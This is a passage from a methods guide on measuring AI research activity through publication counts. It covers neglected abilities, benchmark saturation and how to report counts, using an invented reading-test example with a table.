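Counts are also a reasonable way to look for neglected abilities, if analysts treat a low count as a reason to investigate. Tolan and colleagues' low figure for metacognition reflected a lack of benchmarks, so analysts should check how many benchmarks cover an ability before searching for documents. If there are none, they should search for research on the ability itself and ask the people who would use the technology what they need. Ott and colleagues found that clinicians wanted help with administrative work, which a count could not have shown.

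An ability with few papers and a low expert rating is a plausible candidate for funding, but if the rating is high, the ability may simply have become easy for AI. Expert ratings complement publication counts because the experts don't base their ratings on how much people publish.

Publications are the right thing to count when studying researchers themselves. Koch and colleagues used them to show that communities were concentrating on fewer datasets, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used them to find out which groups set records. These conclusions are about how researchers behave, so they don't depend on more papers bringing better systems.

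### How to report a count

The invented reading test from the beginning illustrates what a useful report would contain. Its best score rose from 86% to 94% while fewer documents mentioned it. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, and the analyst reads 50 randomly chosen documents from each year to see which ones report running it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention the test | 300 | 210 |
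| Documents that mention any benchmark on the list | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| The test's share | 5% | 3% |
| Documents in the sample of 50 that ran the test | 30 | 20 |
| Estimated documents that ran the test | 180 | 84 |
| Best score | 86% | 94% |
| Fifth-best score | 78% | 92% |
| Saturation index | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Absolute numbers should appear alongside shares. The share fell by 40%, while the number of mentions fell by 30%. Part of the fall in the share comes from growth elsewhere on the list, which readers can see only with the yearly totals.

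**The list of benchmarks needs dates.** Nine new reading tests appeared in year 2. If the analyst's list predates them, the fall may only mean that researchers switched tests. The analyst should publish the search terms, the date of the search, and when each benchmark joined or left the list. Separate series for the original and updated lists would also help. If the archive changes, the old and new counts should overlap by at least one year.

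**Documents that run a benchmark should be counted separately from those that only mention it.** The number of documents that ran the test fell by more than half, much more steeply than the number that mentioned it. With samples of 50, the estimates have 95% intervals of roughly 139 to 221 and 55 to 113, so the drop is larger than chance would explain. Another way to count use is to take benchmarks only from where results appear, as Akhtar and colleagues did with the evaluation sections of developers' reports. This leaves out tests mentioned only as background.

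Scores and saturation status should appear in the same table. By year 2 the five best systems scored so close together that the test hardly separated them, so mastery is a likely reason for the fall in use. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can mean a task is solved, if the test was valid. If the best score had been stuck at 40%, the same fall in use would more likely mean that researchers had given up or found a better test.

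A chart's title should describe what the analyst counted, such as "Papers that ran a reading benchmark." To be titled "Progress in machine reading," the chart would need to show benchmark scores, and preferably results on new texts that no benchmark includes.
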